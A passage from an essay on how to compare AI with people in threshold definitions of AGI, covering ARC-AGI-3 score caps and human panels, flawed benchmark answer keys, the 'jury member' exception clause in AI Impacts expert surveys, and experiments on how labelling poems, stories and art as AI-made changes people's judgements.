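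An AI can therefore beat the baseline on a level, but not on the test as a whole. Take a game with five levels and a baseline of 10 actions on each. An AI that finishes every level in 5 actions scores 100 percent, and so does one that takes exactly 10. An AI that takes 8 actions on the first four levels and 11 on the last also scores 100 percent, because its surplus on the easy levels makes up for the hard one:

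$$\frac{(1+2+3+4) \times 1.15 + 5 \times (10/11)^2}{15} \approx 1.04,$$

which the cap on the environment cuts to 1. The foundation's statement that a score of 100 percent means matching the median player on every level is slightly too strong.

momom2, a forum commenter who read the paper, complained that scoring of this kind prevents anyone from measuring superhuman performance. That is right about the headline number. A threshold definition that relied on it could establish that a system matches people at these games, but never that it significantly outperforms them.

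The human score of 100 percent describes a panel rather than a single person, because the foundation accepted an environment if at least two people out of about ten finished it. In the 25 environments that it has made public, which are easier than the private ones, people made 342 attempts and finished the whole game in 145 of them, or 42 percent. All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only two of the twelve who tried another did. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* similarly argues that the leaderboard for the previous version of the test should have listed people at about 53 percent instead of 100. So there was always a lot of room to finish more of these games than a typical person, and perhaps more than any single person, but no room to finish more than the panel.

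### How machines caught up

Much of the early gap came from how the models were connected to the games. The foundation's standard setup now lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a different setup for its GPT-5.6 Sol model. This setup kept the model's earlier reasoning between moves and compressed the record when it grew too long. In one game where no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with this setup. The foundation now reports results for both kinds of setup.

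In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent on the adapted one. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and became the first model to reach 100 percent on the adapted one, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on the standard setup, at 81.2 percent.

The foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard setup, which also makes it easier to compare companies. But the adapted setup seems fairer for comparing AI with people. The human players could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, and most would surely have done worse with only their written notes. A regulator who wanted to know what a system can do would also want to see it at its best.

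The headline score can't go above 100 percent, so the evidence that machines have passed people comes from the raw action counts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares these level by level. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected machines to need much more exploration than people even once they could solve the games. The human baseline is the median successful player. Showing that the model beats all humans would require comparing it with the best player on each level, where the gap must be smaller.

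People cost much less than GPT-6 Astra. The model's best run cost $18,817 for 55 environments, or about $340 each. The foundation paid its human players about $12.78 per attempted game, plus $5 for each game they solved. If they succeeded 42 percent of the time, as on the public games, that is about $35 per solved game. The private games are harder, so the true figure is probably higher, but GPT-6 Astra would still have cost several times as much. The foundation also priced the energy a player's brain uses as if it were electricity, and got less than a tenth of a cent per game. A definition of superintelligence that counted cost might have ranked GPT-6 Astra below people at these games, even though it needs half as many moves.

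### When people write the answer key

Some ceilings belong to the test and not to the task. If a share $e$ of the official answers is wrong, a system that answers every question correctly loses those marks and scores only

$$c = 1 - e.$$

Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had experts recheck 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that AI companies used for years to compare their models. They estimated that 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, which puts the ceiling at about 93.5 percent. This ceiling is approximate because test-takers can still match the answer key on some badly worded questions. A system that scores 97 percent on such an exam has probably learned some of the wrong answers, and is not better than one that scores 93.

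Harder exams can have less accurate answer keys because fewer people can check them. Specialists wrote the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam to test the limit of expert knowledge. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse examined the chemistry and biology questions and found that about 29 percent of the official answers conflicted with published research. The exam's organisers did their own review and estimated a figure closer to 18 percent. In early 2026 OpenAI reported a similar problem with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems with automatic tests. It audited 138 problems that its models often failed and found that in at least 59 percent of them, the tests rejected working programs. A flawless programmer could therefore fail about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole set.

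The older ARC puzzles may have a small ceiling of this kind. In ARC Prize's results table, ten model releases from three companies score exactly 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test, and no model scores higher. A puzzle may have a wrong official answer or examples that fit more than one rule, or these models may all share a weakness. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, one person who attempted all 100 puzzles in a private set scored 98 percent, but that result fits either explanation.

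Researchers can correct wrong answers in an answer key if there is a fact to check them against, but for some tasks there is only opinion. Whether an online comment is rude, for example, depends on what people think of it, so researchers ask several people to label it and take the majority view as correct. A machine can easily beat any one of these people at matching that view, even though people decide what is right.

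Suppose 80 percent of people hold one opinion about each comment in a test, 20 percent hold the other, and the people in the minority change from comment to comment. The table compares a system that always gives the more common opinion with an additional person who gives their own opinion.

| Who sets the correct answer | System giving the common opinion | One more person |
|---|---|---|
| One labeller | 80% | 68% |
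| Majority of three | 89.6% | 73.8% |
| Majority of five | 94.2% | 76.5% |
| Majority of everyone | 100% | 80% |

With five labellers, the minority opinion wins by chance on 5.8 percent of comments, so no system can expect to score above 94.2 percent. A system at that ceiling would still score almost 18 points higher than the extra person. Its lead comes from avoiding the 20 percent of cases in which an individual holds the minority opinion, not from understanding rudeness better than people collectively do.

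Small panels do get the majority answer wrong. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 labels for each of thousands of short reasoning questions, many of which had split the original five labellers. The majority answer among the 100 labels often differed from that of the original five. A larger panel raises the ceiling on the test, but it doesn't bring individual labellers any closer to that ceiling. A labeller who sees the same question twice may also give different answers.

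The person in this example is at a disadvantage because they give their own opinion while the system predicts other people's. Someone who instead guessed what most people would say could score much better than 80 percent, and a very good guesser might be close to the ceiling. "Is this comment rude?" and "Would most people call this comment rude?" are different tasks. If the tester marks both against the majority answer, a machine has much more room to beat people at the first.

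## The jury member clause in surveys of AI researchers

Human-origin tasks are those whose value depends partly on a person doing them. The largest surveys of AI experts handle these tasks with an exception clause, an instruction inside a definition to leave certain things out.

The surveys ask AI researchers when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, which they define as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They ask respondents to ignore any aspects of a task for which being human is "intrinsically advantageous", such as "being accepted as a jury member". The final instruction, "Think feasibility, not adoption", means respondents should forecast when people could build such machines, even if nobody would use them.

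The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls this definition a very high bar because it covers all tasks, not only intellectual ones. Read literally, the definition may be impossible to meet, because the jury member clause excludes only tasks where being human is an advantage, which leaves in human-ceiling tasks such as short sums. Most respondents presumably took "better" to include speed or reliability, or didn't think about such cases.

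### Diners who prefer human waiters

The jury member clause dates from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which Katja Grace and John Salvatier ran with three collaborators. They adapted a question that Müller and Bostrom had used a few years earlier, about machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. Grace and Salvatier changed the definition partly because they feared people had taken it to mean a fairly low level of performance. Requiring machines to do "every task" fixed that, but it also meant that a single job only a person could hold would make HLMI impossible.

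AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) probably gives the reason for the clause, although it discusses how to define "human-level AI", not the survey question. If AI can't fully compete for the job of waiter merely because a small group of diners prefers human waiters, this "will not make a large difference to anything", so a definition that required machines to replace people in every economically useful skill would set the bar too high.

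Let $q_H$ and $q_M$ be the quality of the human's and the machine's work, leaving aside who did it, and let $b$ be the extra worth of having a person do it. Without the clause, the machine does better only if

$$q_M > q_H + b,$$

and with the clause it needs only $q_M > q_H$. If a waiter's service is worth 80 points and a robot's 90, the robot wins with most diners, for whom $b = 0$. With a diner for whom $b = 15$ it loses by 90 to 95. That diner's taste could hold up HLMI under the first rule but not under the second.

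The instruction about adoption overlaps with the clause here, since a diner who avoids robot waiters is also declining to adopt them. The two would differ if a licensing law kept robots out of restaurants where every diner would have liked them. In that case $b$ would be zero, and adoption would be the only obstacle.

### Forecasts for tasks and for occupations

Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost identical questions. In October 2023, they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results two years later in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Of the respondents, 1,714 answered the HLMI question and another 774 forecast "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The labor question included the same clause,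 with "occupations" in place of "tasks".

Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave these dates for a 50 percent chance:

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 69-year gap in 2023 is strange, because if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would be left. The raw answers from 2016 are even stranger. The median respondent put HLMI 40 years away, but those asked about particular jobs put the automation of AI research alone 50 years away. Respondents asked for the probability within 20 years gave a median of 10 percent for HLMI and 0.01 percent for full automation of labour.

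"We do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts", Grace and colleagues write. The framing of the questions may have caused it, or respondents may not see tasks and occupations as so closely connected. The questions also differed in other ways. Only the HLMI question asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about full automation had first made forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated.

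None of this shows how the clause affected answers, because both questions included it. Measuring its effect would have required omitting it for a random half of respondents. The clause may have worked less well in the occupations question, since someone who had just picked "priest" as the last job to be automated might find it hard to set aside the part that needs a human. The published forecasts can't confirm this guess.

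People do overlook such instructions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, though respondents had been told to disregard adoption. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that her team had test respondents talk through the questions aloud, which should have caught the worst misreadings. Even so, a 2019 survey reported by Horowitz (2022) in *Forecasting AI Progress* suggests that small changes of wording make little difference. Researchers in that survey put a 50 percent chance on machines doing "every or almost every task" by 2060, only a year earlier than the 2016 forecast for "every task", even though "almost" makes the milestone easier to reach. The comparison is loose because the surveys differed in other ways, but many respondents may have been answering a vaguer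 question about very capable AI.

The headline date of 2047 therefore needs careful interpretation. AI Impacts admitted in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, its announcement of the 2022 results, that its HLMI figure "biasedly" left out the answers about full automation. Its later analysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pools the two questions and gives a 20 percent chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80 percent chance by 2103.

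### Newer forecasts

These forecasts are now old, and at least some of the researchers' expectations were much too slow. The 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents, and AI Impacts sums up their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

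Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent forecasts, from April and May 2026. Its definition of AGI has no jury clause. A system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The remaining 10 percent can include some tasks that need a person, but a system couldn't meet the definition if any of these occupations consisted mostly of such tasks.

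The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, expected that agreement in 2050. Superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, expected it in 2047. These dates are surprisingly late, given that the definition is easier to meet than that of HLMI. They may be late partly because respondents were predicting when most panellists would agree, which could take a while.

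Other groups expect very capable AI much sooner. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group, roughly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This definition covers one occupation in which employers mostly care about results, so the jury problem hardly comes up.

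### What a juror does

The clause excludes "aspects of tasks", not whole tasks, so respondents shouldn't exclude jury service entirely. Much of a juror's work is ordinary thinking, such as following weeks of testimony, noticing when a witness contradicts an earlier statement, and deciding whether the evidence meets the standard of proof.

Testers could compare people and machines at this. They could stage and film a hundred incidents, have witnesses testify about what they saw, and count correct verdicts. If the best human juror got 80 right and a machine got 95, the machine would pass a margin of 5 points easily. (Real trials are less useful for this, because often nobody knows for certain what happened.)

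A juror is also a peer of the accused. In countries with jury trials, defendants have to accept the verdict partly because it comes from fellow citizens, who live under the same law and could one day be on trial themselves. Accuracy can't give a machine that standing, but it can't give it to a foreigner either. A French detective who weighed evidence better than any American still couldn't sit on an American jury, and nobody would conclude that the detective was worse at reasoning. This difference between being ineligible for a role and lacking the ability it requires seems to me the best argument for the clause.

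Some of a juror's work is harder to sort, such as deciding whether a driver behaved as a reasonable person would. A machine might predict what most local people would say better than any one juror could, just as it can beat a single labeller at predicting whether most people would find a comment rude. But the law requires the jurors to decide the verdict themselves, so even an accurate prediction of their decision couldn't replace it. Jurors also sometimes acquit against the evidence because they think a law is unjust. The clause excludes their authority to do that from the comparison, but it doesn't exclude the quality of their moral reasoning, which there is no agreed way to score.

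### Who decides what is intrinsic

In the surveys, each respondent decides which human advantages are intrinsic. One researcher might exclude only the juror's standing, while another also excludes a therapist's warmth and a teacher's example. This does limited harm in a survey that produces rough estimates anyway, but it would matter a lot in a law, because the parties would have reasons to disagree. A developer trying to escape a ban would want few exclusions, so that its system kept failing tasks that counted. It might argue that comforting the bereaved is an ordinary skill that its system lacks, while the regulator replied that mourners simply want a human. A company that wanted to announce AGI would favor more exclusions, as the regulator would.

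One possible test of whether a human advantage is intrinsic is to keep the work the same and change only who did it. People may fold laundry better than a robot, but a shirt that a robot folded equally well would be worth just as much, so that advantage isn't intrinsic. A machine's verdict would lack something even if it matched the jury's word for word. But an advantage that comes from plain prejudice also passes this test. If a patient distrusts a correct diagnosis because it came from a machine, the human doctor has an advantage, but it might vanish within a few years as patients get used to machines, and "intrinsically" suggests something more lasting.

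### Outcome and process

The economist Daniel Susskind asks what paid work would remain if machines could do every economically useful task more productively than people. Some might remain just because leaving people idle would be wasteful. In Susskind's example, even if Lionel Messi were the world's fastest knitter, he would do better to play football and leave the knitting to others. People could likewise keep jobs that machines do better, so the survival of human jobs wouldn't show that machines had failed to meet a threshold definition.

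The other reasons concern how a task is done rather than its outcome. Susskind thinks people may prefer a human process on aesthetic grounds, as when visitors to the Sistine Chapel marvel that a person painted the ceiling. Experiments on labelled art test how strong this preference is. People may also value human achievement. Garry Kasparov wondered whether professional chess would survive once a machine could beat the world champion, but the game became more popular than ever because people like to watch other people push their limits.

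Empathy is a third ground for preference, and Susskind is stricter about it. Many customers turned out to want only the outcome and were content with automated checkouts and tax software, although professionals often say that their work needs a personal touch. Machines can also be good at recognising what someone feels, but in Susskind's view they can't feel it too unless they become conscious in some sense. This limit matters to a dying patient who wants another being to share their suffering and not just manage it well.

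Moral reasons are different because they concern who ought to do a task, whatever anyone would prefer. Many people believe that a human should decide a criminal sentence or whether to fire a weapon. Some hold that only humans can make real moral judgements, others that only humans can be held responsible, and others that there is a kind of solidarity when one person judges another. The juror's standing as a peer fits best among these moral reasons. A defendant might well prefer a machine if it were more likely to acquit the innocent, but that preference would not settle whether a machine ought to give the verdict.

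Susskind doubts that all of these reasons will last. Most people would accept a machine doctor if it were sufficiently better than a human one. In the notation above, $b$ is large for some people but rarely infinite, so a big enough improvement in $q_M$ can outweigh it. Tastes could also reverse, making $b$ negative. Listeners might one day value a piece of music because a machine made it, drawing on far more human experience than any composer could have.

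Moral reasons for preferring humans last longer only if they don't depend on outcomes. Someone who wants human judges because they explain their decisions better has a reason to switch once machines give better explanations. This doesn't apply to someone who thinks a person must be judged by a person whatever the results, though Susskind expects even that view to become harder to maintain as machines' results improve.

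If Susskind is right, a definition without an exception clause would partly measure public taste. A robot waiter could fail it one year and pass it the next without any change to the robot, because the last few diners who objected to robot waiters had stopped minding. The clause removes $b$ from the comparison, so the result depends on the quality of the work, provided that someone can separate that quality from $b$.

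## Poems, paintings and stories labelled as human or AI work

In June 1949 the British neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in a lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet or compose a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt". He also required the machine to know that it had written the work, so a perfect sonnet alone would not have satisfied him.

Alan Turing told The Times that the comparison was a little unfair, because another machine would better appreciate a machine's sonnet. He replied more seriously a year later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He argued that by Jefferson's standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine, and nobody could be sure that other people think either, though in practice people politely assume that they do. Turing proposed questioning the machine like a student in an oral exam.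 An examiner might ask why a sonnet mentions a summer's day and not a spring day, and the machine might answer that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. Turing doubted that Jefferson would still dismiss the machine as an easy trick if it kept giving answers like that.

A machine with feelings would have met Jefferson's demand, so he was not quite asking for a human poet. But as with human-origin tasks, success depended on something a reader can't find in the text, whereas Turing wanted to judge only the machine's answers.

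Researchers have since tested both ideas. In blind comparisons, people judge works without knowing who made them. In label experiments, everyone sees the same work, and researchers change only what they say about its maker. In the notation used for the jury member clause, blind comparisons mostly measure the difference in quality, $q_M - q_H$, and label experiments measure $b$, the extra worth of having a person do it.

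### Blind comparisons

In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery gave 1,634 people ten poems each, five by a well-known poet and five that ChatGPT 3.5 had written in that poet's style. They correctly identified a poem as human or AI 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second study, with 696 people, the AI poems got higher ratings than the human ones. Porter and Machery suggested that people who seldom read poetry like poems they can follow, and mistake difficult human poems for nonsense written by a machine.

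In 2025 Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon compared passages by AI models with passages by writers who had graduate training, all in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Expert readers strongly preferred the human passages when the models were only prompted. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on an author's complete works, the experts preferred ChatGPT's passages.

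In one of the largest tests with pictures, a blogger in 2024 posted 50 pictures, 24 by human artists and 26 by AI, and asked readers which were which. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers of 11,123 people and found that the median person got 60 percent right. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (Shen, Carrera and colleagues, 2026) cites two other studies in which accuracy was about 61 and 62 percent. People can tell the difference a little better than chance, but this doesn't seem to make them like the AI pictures less. AI pictures made up 55.6 percent of people's favourites, but only 52.2 percent of the other pictures the same people judged. However, people who make AI art had chosen the AI pictures, and the blogger had removed any with obvious defects. AI pictures chosen by a machine might have done worse.

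People also tended to believe that their favourite was human work. They called it human 76.6 percent of the time, while everyone else called the same pictures human 54.6 percent of the time. This was true of AI favourites as much as of human ones, and it was true even of people who dislike AI art:

| Opinion of AI art | Favourite was AI-made | Of those, believed it human-made | Had an AI-made favourite and believed it human-made |
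|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most negative) | 47% | 80% | 37% |
| 2 | 53% | 78% | 41% |
| 3 | 55% | 69% | 38% |
| 4 | 60% | 64% | 39% |
| 5 (most positive) | 60% | 56% | 34% |

More than a third of the people who most disliked AI art had an AI picture as their favourite and thought a person had made it.

This complicates the idea that a blind comparison measures quality alone. People who don't know who made a picture will guess, and the guess may affect how much they like it. In the blog test, people took human pictures for human work 63 percent of the time and AI pictures 42 percent of the time. Suppose that believing in a human maker adds $b$ to a picture's worth. Then the AI picture's average lead in a blind comparison is

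$$(q_M + 0.42b) - (q_H + 0.63b) = (q_M - q_H) - 0.21b.$$

Hiding the maker therefore removes about four fifths of $b$, and the rest still favours the human artists. With Porter and Machery's poems, however, accuracy was below 50 percent, so readers took ChatGPT's poems for human work more often than they did the poets' poems. ChatGPT's poems would therefore have received more of the human bonus.

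The calculation assumes that belief causes liking. People may instead like a picture first and conclude from that reaction that a person must have made it. Chen and colleagues find some support for this in poetry, where readers rated each poem before guessing whether a human or an AI wrote it. With each extra point on a seven-point scale, readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess "human". If liking comes first, the guess doesn't distort the comparison. The data can't distinguish between the two explanations, and both may be true.

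### One work, two labels

In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans report 16 experiments with 27,491 people. In the first, people read one of six poems by ChatGPT. Half were told that ChatGPT had written it, and half that "a poet" had. Everyone then rated the poem's quality and creativity and how much they enjoyed it. Later experiments used stories, described the AI in more human terms or presented the text as a collaboration between a person and an AI.

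Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* reports that the AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2 percent across all 16 experiments. None of the variations reliably removed the penalty. If the penalty is proportional to quality, an AI text would need to be only about 7 percent better than a human one to get the same rating when both are labelled accurately. An earlier draft by the same three researchers, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), had reported that disclosure made no meaningful difference.

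*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (2025), a meta-analysis, combined dozens of earlier results. Knowing that AI was involved had a small negative effect on what people perceived in a work and how they felt about it, and a moderate negative effect on how meaningful they found it. Results varied widely between studies, and also with the viewers' age and the style of the art, so there is probably no single value of $b$ for "art".

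The value of $b$ can also depend on what other works are shown. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports experiments in which pictures labelled as human work gained from being shown beside pictures labelled as AI work. Columbia Business School concludes from this research that human artists may be able to protect their prices by clearly distinguishing their work from AI pieces.

Some studies do not separate the effect of quality from the effect of the label. In *The Art That Poses Back* (2026), researchers showed contemporary artists imitations of their own work and told them that AI had made the imitations. The average score was 4.83 out of 10. Resentment at being copied may have lowered the scores, but one artist complained that the pictures looked like the Munich academy around 1900, which is a criticism of the pictures themselves.

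### What people pay

In *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (2025), the economist Martin Abel and the scholar of Russian Reed Johnson tested whether people who rate AI work lower will also pay less for it. They recruited 654 Americans online and told all of them about the author Jason Brown. Everyone then read the same story, written by GPT-4 in Brown's style, about a professor struggling to finish a novel. The researchers told half of the participants that ChatGPT had written it and let the other half assume that Brown had.

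The story broke off as the professor began to answer a student's email. To read the ending, people could offer part of a 50-cent bonus or up to six minutes of typing. They knew that a random draw would set the required amount, and that anyone who had offered at least that much would give only the required amount and read the ending. A person's offer determined whether they could read it but not how much they gave, so nobody could gain by offering more or less than the ending was worth to them.

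Readers rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower when they thought an AI had written it. But the average offer, about 18 cents, differed by only 0.2 cents between the groups, and the time people offered to spend typing differed by about two seconds. About 37 percent of participants said afterwards that they would pay more for human writing. The AI label lowered these participants' ratings by half a standard deviation but made almost no difference to their offers.

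This is weaker evidence against a money penalty than it looks. Across all participants, a rating one standard deviation higher went with an offer 4.8 cents higher. If the label's effect on ratings carried over to money at that rate, offers should have fallen by

$$0.28 \times 4.8 \approx 1.3 \text{ cents}.$$

The margin of error on the difference was about 2 cents, so the experiment could easily have missed a fall of that size. It shows that the label didn't make people refuse to pay, but the results fit a small penalty in proportion to the ratings about as well as no penalty.

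In an experiment by Graelin Mandel and Alex Imas, described in Imas's *What will be scarce?*, people bid on physical art prints whose descriptions varied in how much AI had contributed to the work. The researchers also varied whether a print was the only copy or one of many. Being the only copy raised bids by 44 percent for human-made work and by 21 percent for AI-made work. Exclusivity therefore lowered the ratio of AI to human bids by about 16 percent, since $1.21/1.44 \approx 0.84$.

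Imas's explanation is that people see AI work as something that could always be reproduced, however few copies exist now. If so, part of $b$ reflects scarcity rather than respect for human effort. But *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) reports that the same research also found that even a little AI involvement lowered bids disproportionately. Scarcity doesn't explain that very well, because a painting that an artist touched up with AI is about as hard to reproduce as one made without it. People may also feel that the machine has contaminated the work.

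The results on stories and prints are compatible. A reader who is curious about what the professor decides will want to find out whoever wrote the story. The owner of a print may tell visitors about the artist and enjoy having the only copy. Abel and Johnson's readers also made their offers in private and halfway through the story, when they were already interested. Someone choosing a novel in a bookshop might well put back one labelled as AI-written without reading it.

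Some collectors have paid a lot for AI work at auction. A robot's portrait of Alan Turing sold for $1.08 million in November 2024, as Columbia Business School notes. A few months later, Christie's held its first AI art auction despite an open letter calling for its cancellation. The sale raised $728,784, according to *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025). For these buyers $b$ may have been negative, since a person's painting of Turing would have been unlikely to make the news. But two keen bidders are enough to produce a high auction price, and the appeal of being among the first to own AI art won't last.

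### What is wrong with a forgery

Philosophers argued about identical works with different makers long before AI. In the late 1930s a museum in Rotterdam acquired *The Supper at Emmaus*, which a leading expert had called a masterpiece by the seventeenth-century painter Johannes Vermeer. In 1945 the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren, under arrest for selling another "Vermeer" to the Nazi leader Hermann Göring, confessed to painting both. People stopped admiring the picture in Rotterdam, although it looked the same.

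Alfred Lessing argued in *What Is Wrong with a Forgery?* (1965) that van Meegeren's picture lost no aesthetic value when people learned it wasn't a Vermeer. In his view, its being a forgery matters no more to its beauty than the painter's age or the price. Lessing thought a forgery lacks originality instead. Vermeer was great partly because he painted that way in the seventeenth century, and van Meegeren could only repeat it. But this originality is a fact about the history of art that nobody can see by looking at the canvas.

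On this view an AI poem is exactly as good as the same words from a person, and people who lower their ratings on seeing the label are making a mistake. Some of Abel and Johnson's results do look like mistakes. Readers found the story more predictable and less atmospheric when they thought ChatGPT had written it, though every word was the same. The label may have changed how they followed the plot, since readers who knew about ChatGPT were more likely to expect the professor to use AI, but it is hard to believe that it made the prose less atmospheric. Some of the penalty probably comes from misjudging quality rather than from preferring human authors, and an exception clause like the one in the surveys wouldn't protect an AI from that error.

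Lessing's point about originality doesn't rule out machines either. An imitation of Emily Dickinson is as unoriginal as van Meegeren's fake Vermeers, whether ChatGPT or a student writes it. A machine that invented a new style would be original in Lessing's sense. If Lessing is right, writing poetry is an ordinary task, and a machine can win at it by writing better poems.

Denis Dutton disagreed in *Artistic Crimes* (1979). He argued that every work of art is a kind of performance, and that appreciating it partly means appreciating what someone achieved, given the problems and materials they had. In his example, a listener admires a recording of a dazzlingly fast piano piece, then learns that an engineer sped up the tape. The sound is the same, but the listener was admiring a pianist's control at that speed, and no pianist had played it that fast. Dutton thought forgery was wrong because it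 likewise misrepresents what its maker achieved. Van Meegeren imitated a famous style well enough to fool experts, which is a different achievement from inventing it.

An AI poem labelled as AI work isn't a forgery, because it misrepresents nothing. But Dutton's view implies that it is a different achievement from a person's poem. A poet who finds the right last line after three weeks has overcome limits of memory, time and patience that a system producing a thousand sonnets a minute doesn't have. A crane can lift more than any weightlifter, but it has neither broken nor failed to break the weightlifting record, because it was never in the competition. Similarly, the AI does a different task from the poet's, with a similar product, so it doesn't fail at the poet's task.

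Some evidence suggests that readers think as Dutton did. In at least two of the experiments by Raj, Berg and Seamans, the AI penalty disappeared or even reversed once they adjusted for how much effort readers thought had gone into the text. This doesn't prove that perceived effort causes the penalty, because someone who dislikes a text may also decide that it took little effort. Dillion, Hester and colleagues (2026), in *The Psychology of Artistic Authenticity*, offer an explanation closer to Jefferson's. Across six studies, people found art more authentic when it seemed to reveal its maker's experience, emotions and intentions, and they found AI art inauthentic even when it was technically impressive.

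Market prices don't show whether Lessing or Dutton is right, because both views could explain them. In *Artificial Authenticity* (2023), the law professor Amy Adler asks why people pay vast sums for originals when they can download or 3D-print identical copies. Lessing could answer that buyers pay for history or status, not beauty. Dutton could answer that they pay for a trace of the artist's achievement.

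For a threshold definition, the disagreement is about how to describe the task, as with the letter of condolence. No machine is eligible for a contest in what a poet can achieve within human limits, but a machine can win a blind comparison of sonnets, which is the more natural test of cognitive ability. Dutton might object that a blind comparison leaves out part of the art, but a machine could sometimes supply that part too. A machine that worked under tight limits could overcome obstacles, and a machine with feelings could write from them. Only someone who values a poem specifically because a human wrote it has a standard that no future machine could meet.

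### Proving that a person made it

Readers with that reason need some way to check who made a work, because looking at it barely helps. In 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" mark that authors can put on a book if a person wrote the text, even if they used AI for minor help such as checking spelling. The scheme relies mainly on the author's word. Content Credentials, a more technical approach, attaches to a file a cryptographic record of how people and programs have changed it. McGurk and Khachaturov point out that such a record doesn't show whether a person's judgement shaped the work. For example, someone who copied out a chatbot's poem by hand could produce a genuine record of a person writing.

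In Chinese communities that commission anime-style drawings, customers pay for an artist's effort and care, and many suspect that artists secretly use AI. An accuser can challenge an artist to an "AI duidu", or drawing bet, a practice Shen and colleagues studied by interviewing 17 people involved. Both sides often deposit money with an intermediary, perhaps two or three times the price of the commission. The artist then draws a new picture on a livestream, to the accuser's specifications, and eligible community members vote on whether the disputed picture was made with AI.

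The livestream tests whether the artist can draw, which doesn't settle who made the disputed picture. A skilled artist who used AI to save time could pass, and an honest one who freezes in front of an audience could fail. None of the finished bets that the interviewees had taken part in ended in the artist's favour. Most of the accusations may have been true, or voters may start out suspicious. The result could also reflect who agreed to be interviewed, since only three of the 17 had been accused themselves.

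What counts as "human-made" is also unclear. TechRadar's *People are now paying real artists to recreate AI-generated art* reported in December 2026 that some people generate a picture with AI and then pay an artist to remake it by hand, sometimes even when they were already happy with the AI version. Similarly, for one work in the Christie's auction, an AI system called Keke generated the image and a group of British painters put it on linen. An artist could paint such a picture live on camera even though the idea and the composition came from a machine. The Chinese communities also disagree about whether an artist may take inspiration from an AI picture or copy a pose from one.

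McGurk and Khachaturov consider the objection that if a machine's work can pass as human, the extra price for human work should collapse. They expect buyers to rely first on artists they know, then on certifying bodies and trusted brokers. That seems plausible for expensive paintings but less so for a poem on a greeting card, because checking who wrote it would cost more than the card.

A machine doesn't succeed at a human-origin task by faking the origin of its work. The person on the blog who hated AI art but loved an AI picture took pleasure in the false belief that a human had made it. If a tester scored only how pleased people were, a machine could win with a false label, much as a system could win at noughts and crosses by bribing its opponent. A tester who wanted honest results would have to either reveal the maker, which brings $b$ back, or hide it and accept that people will guess.

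A certificate can't close this gap completely, since usually only the author knows how the text was written. The "Human Authored" mark adds a promise from a named person, who risks their reputation, and possibly a lawsuit, if they are lying.

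## Giving evidence in court

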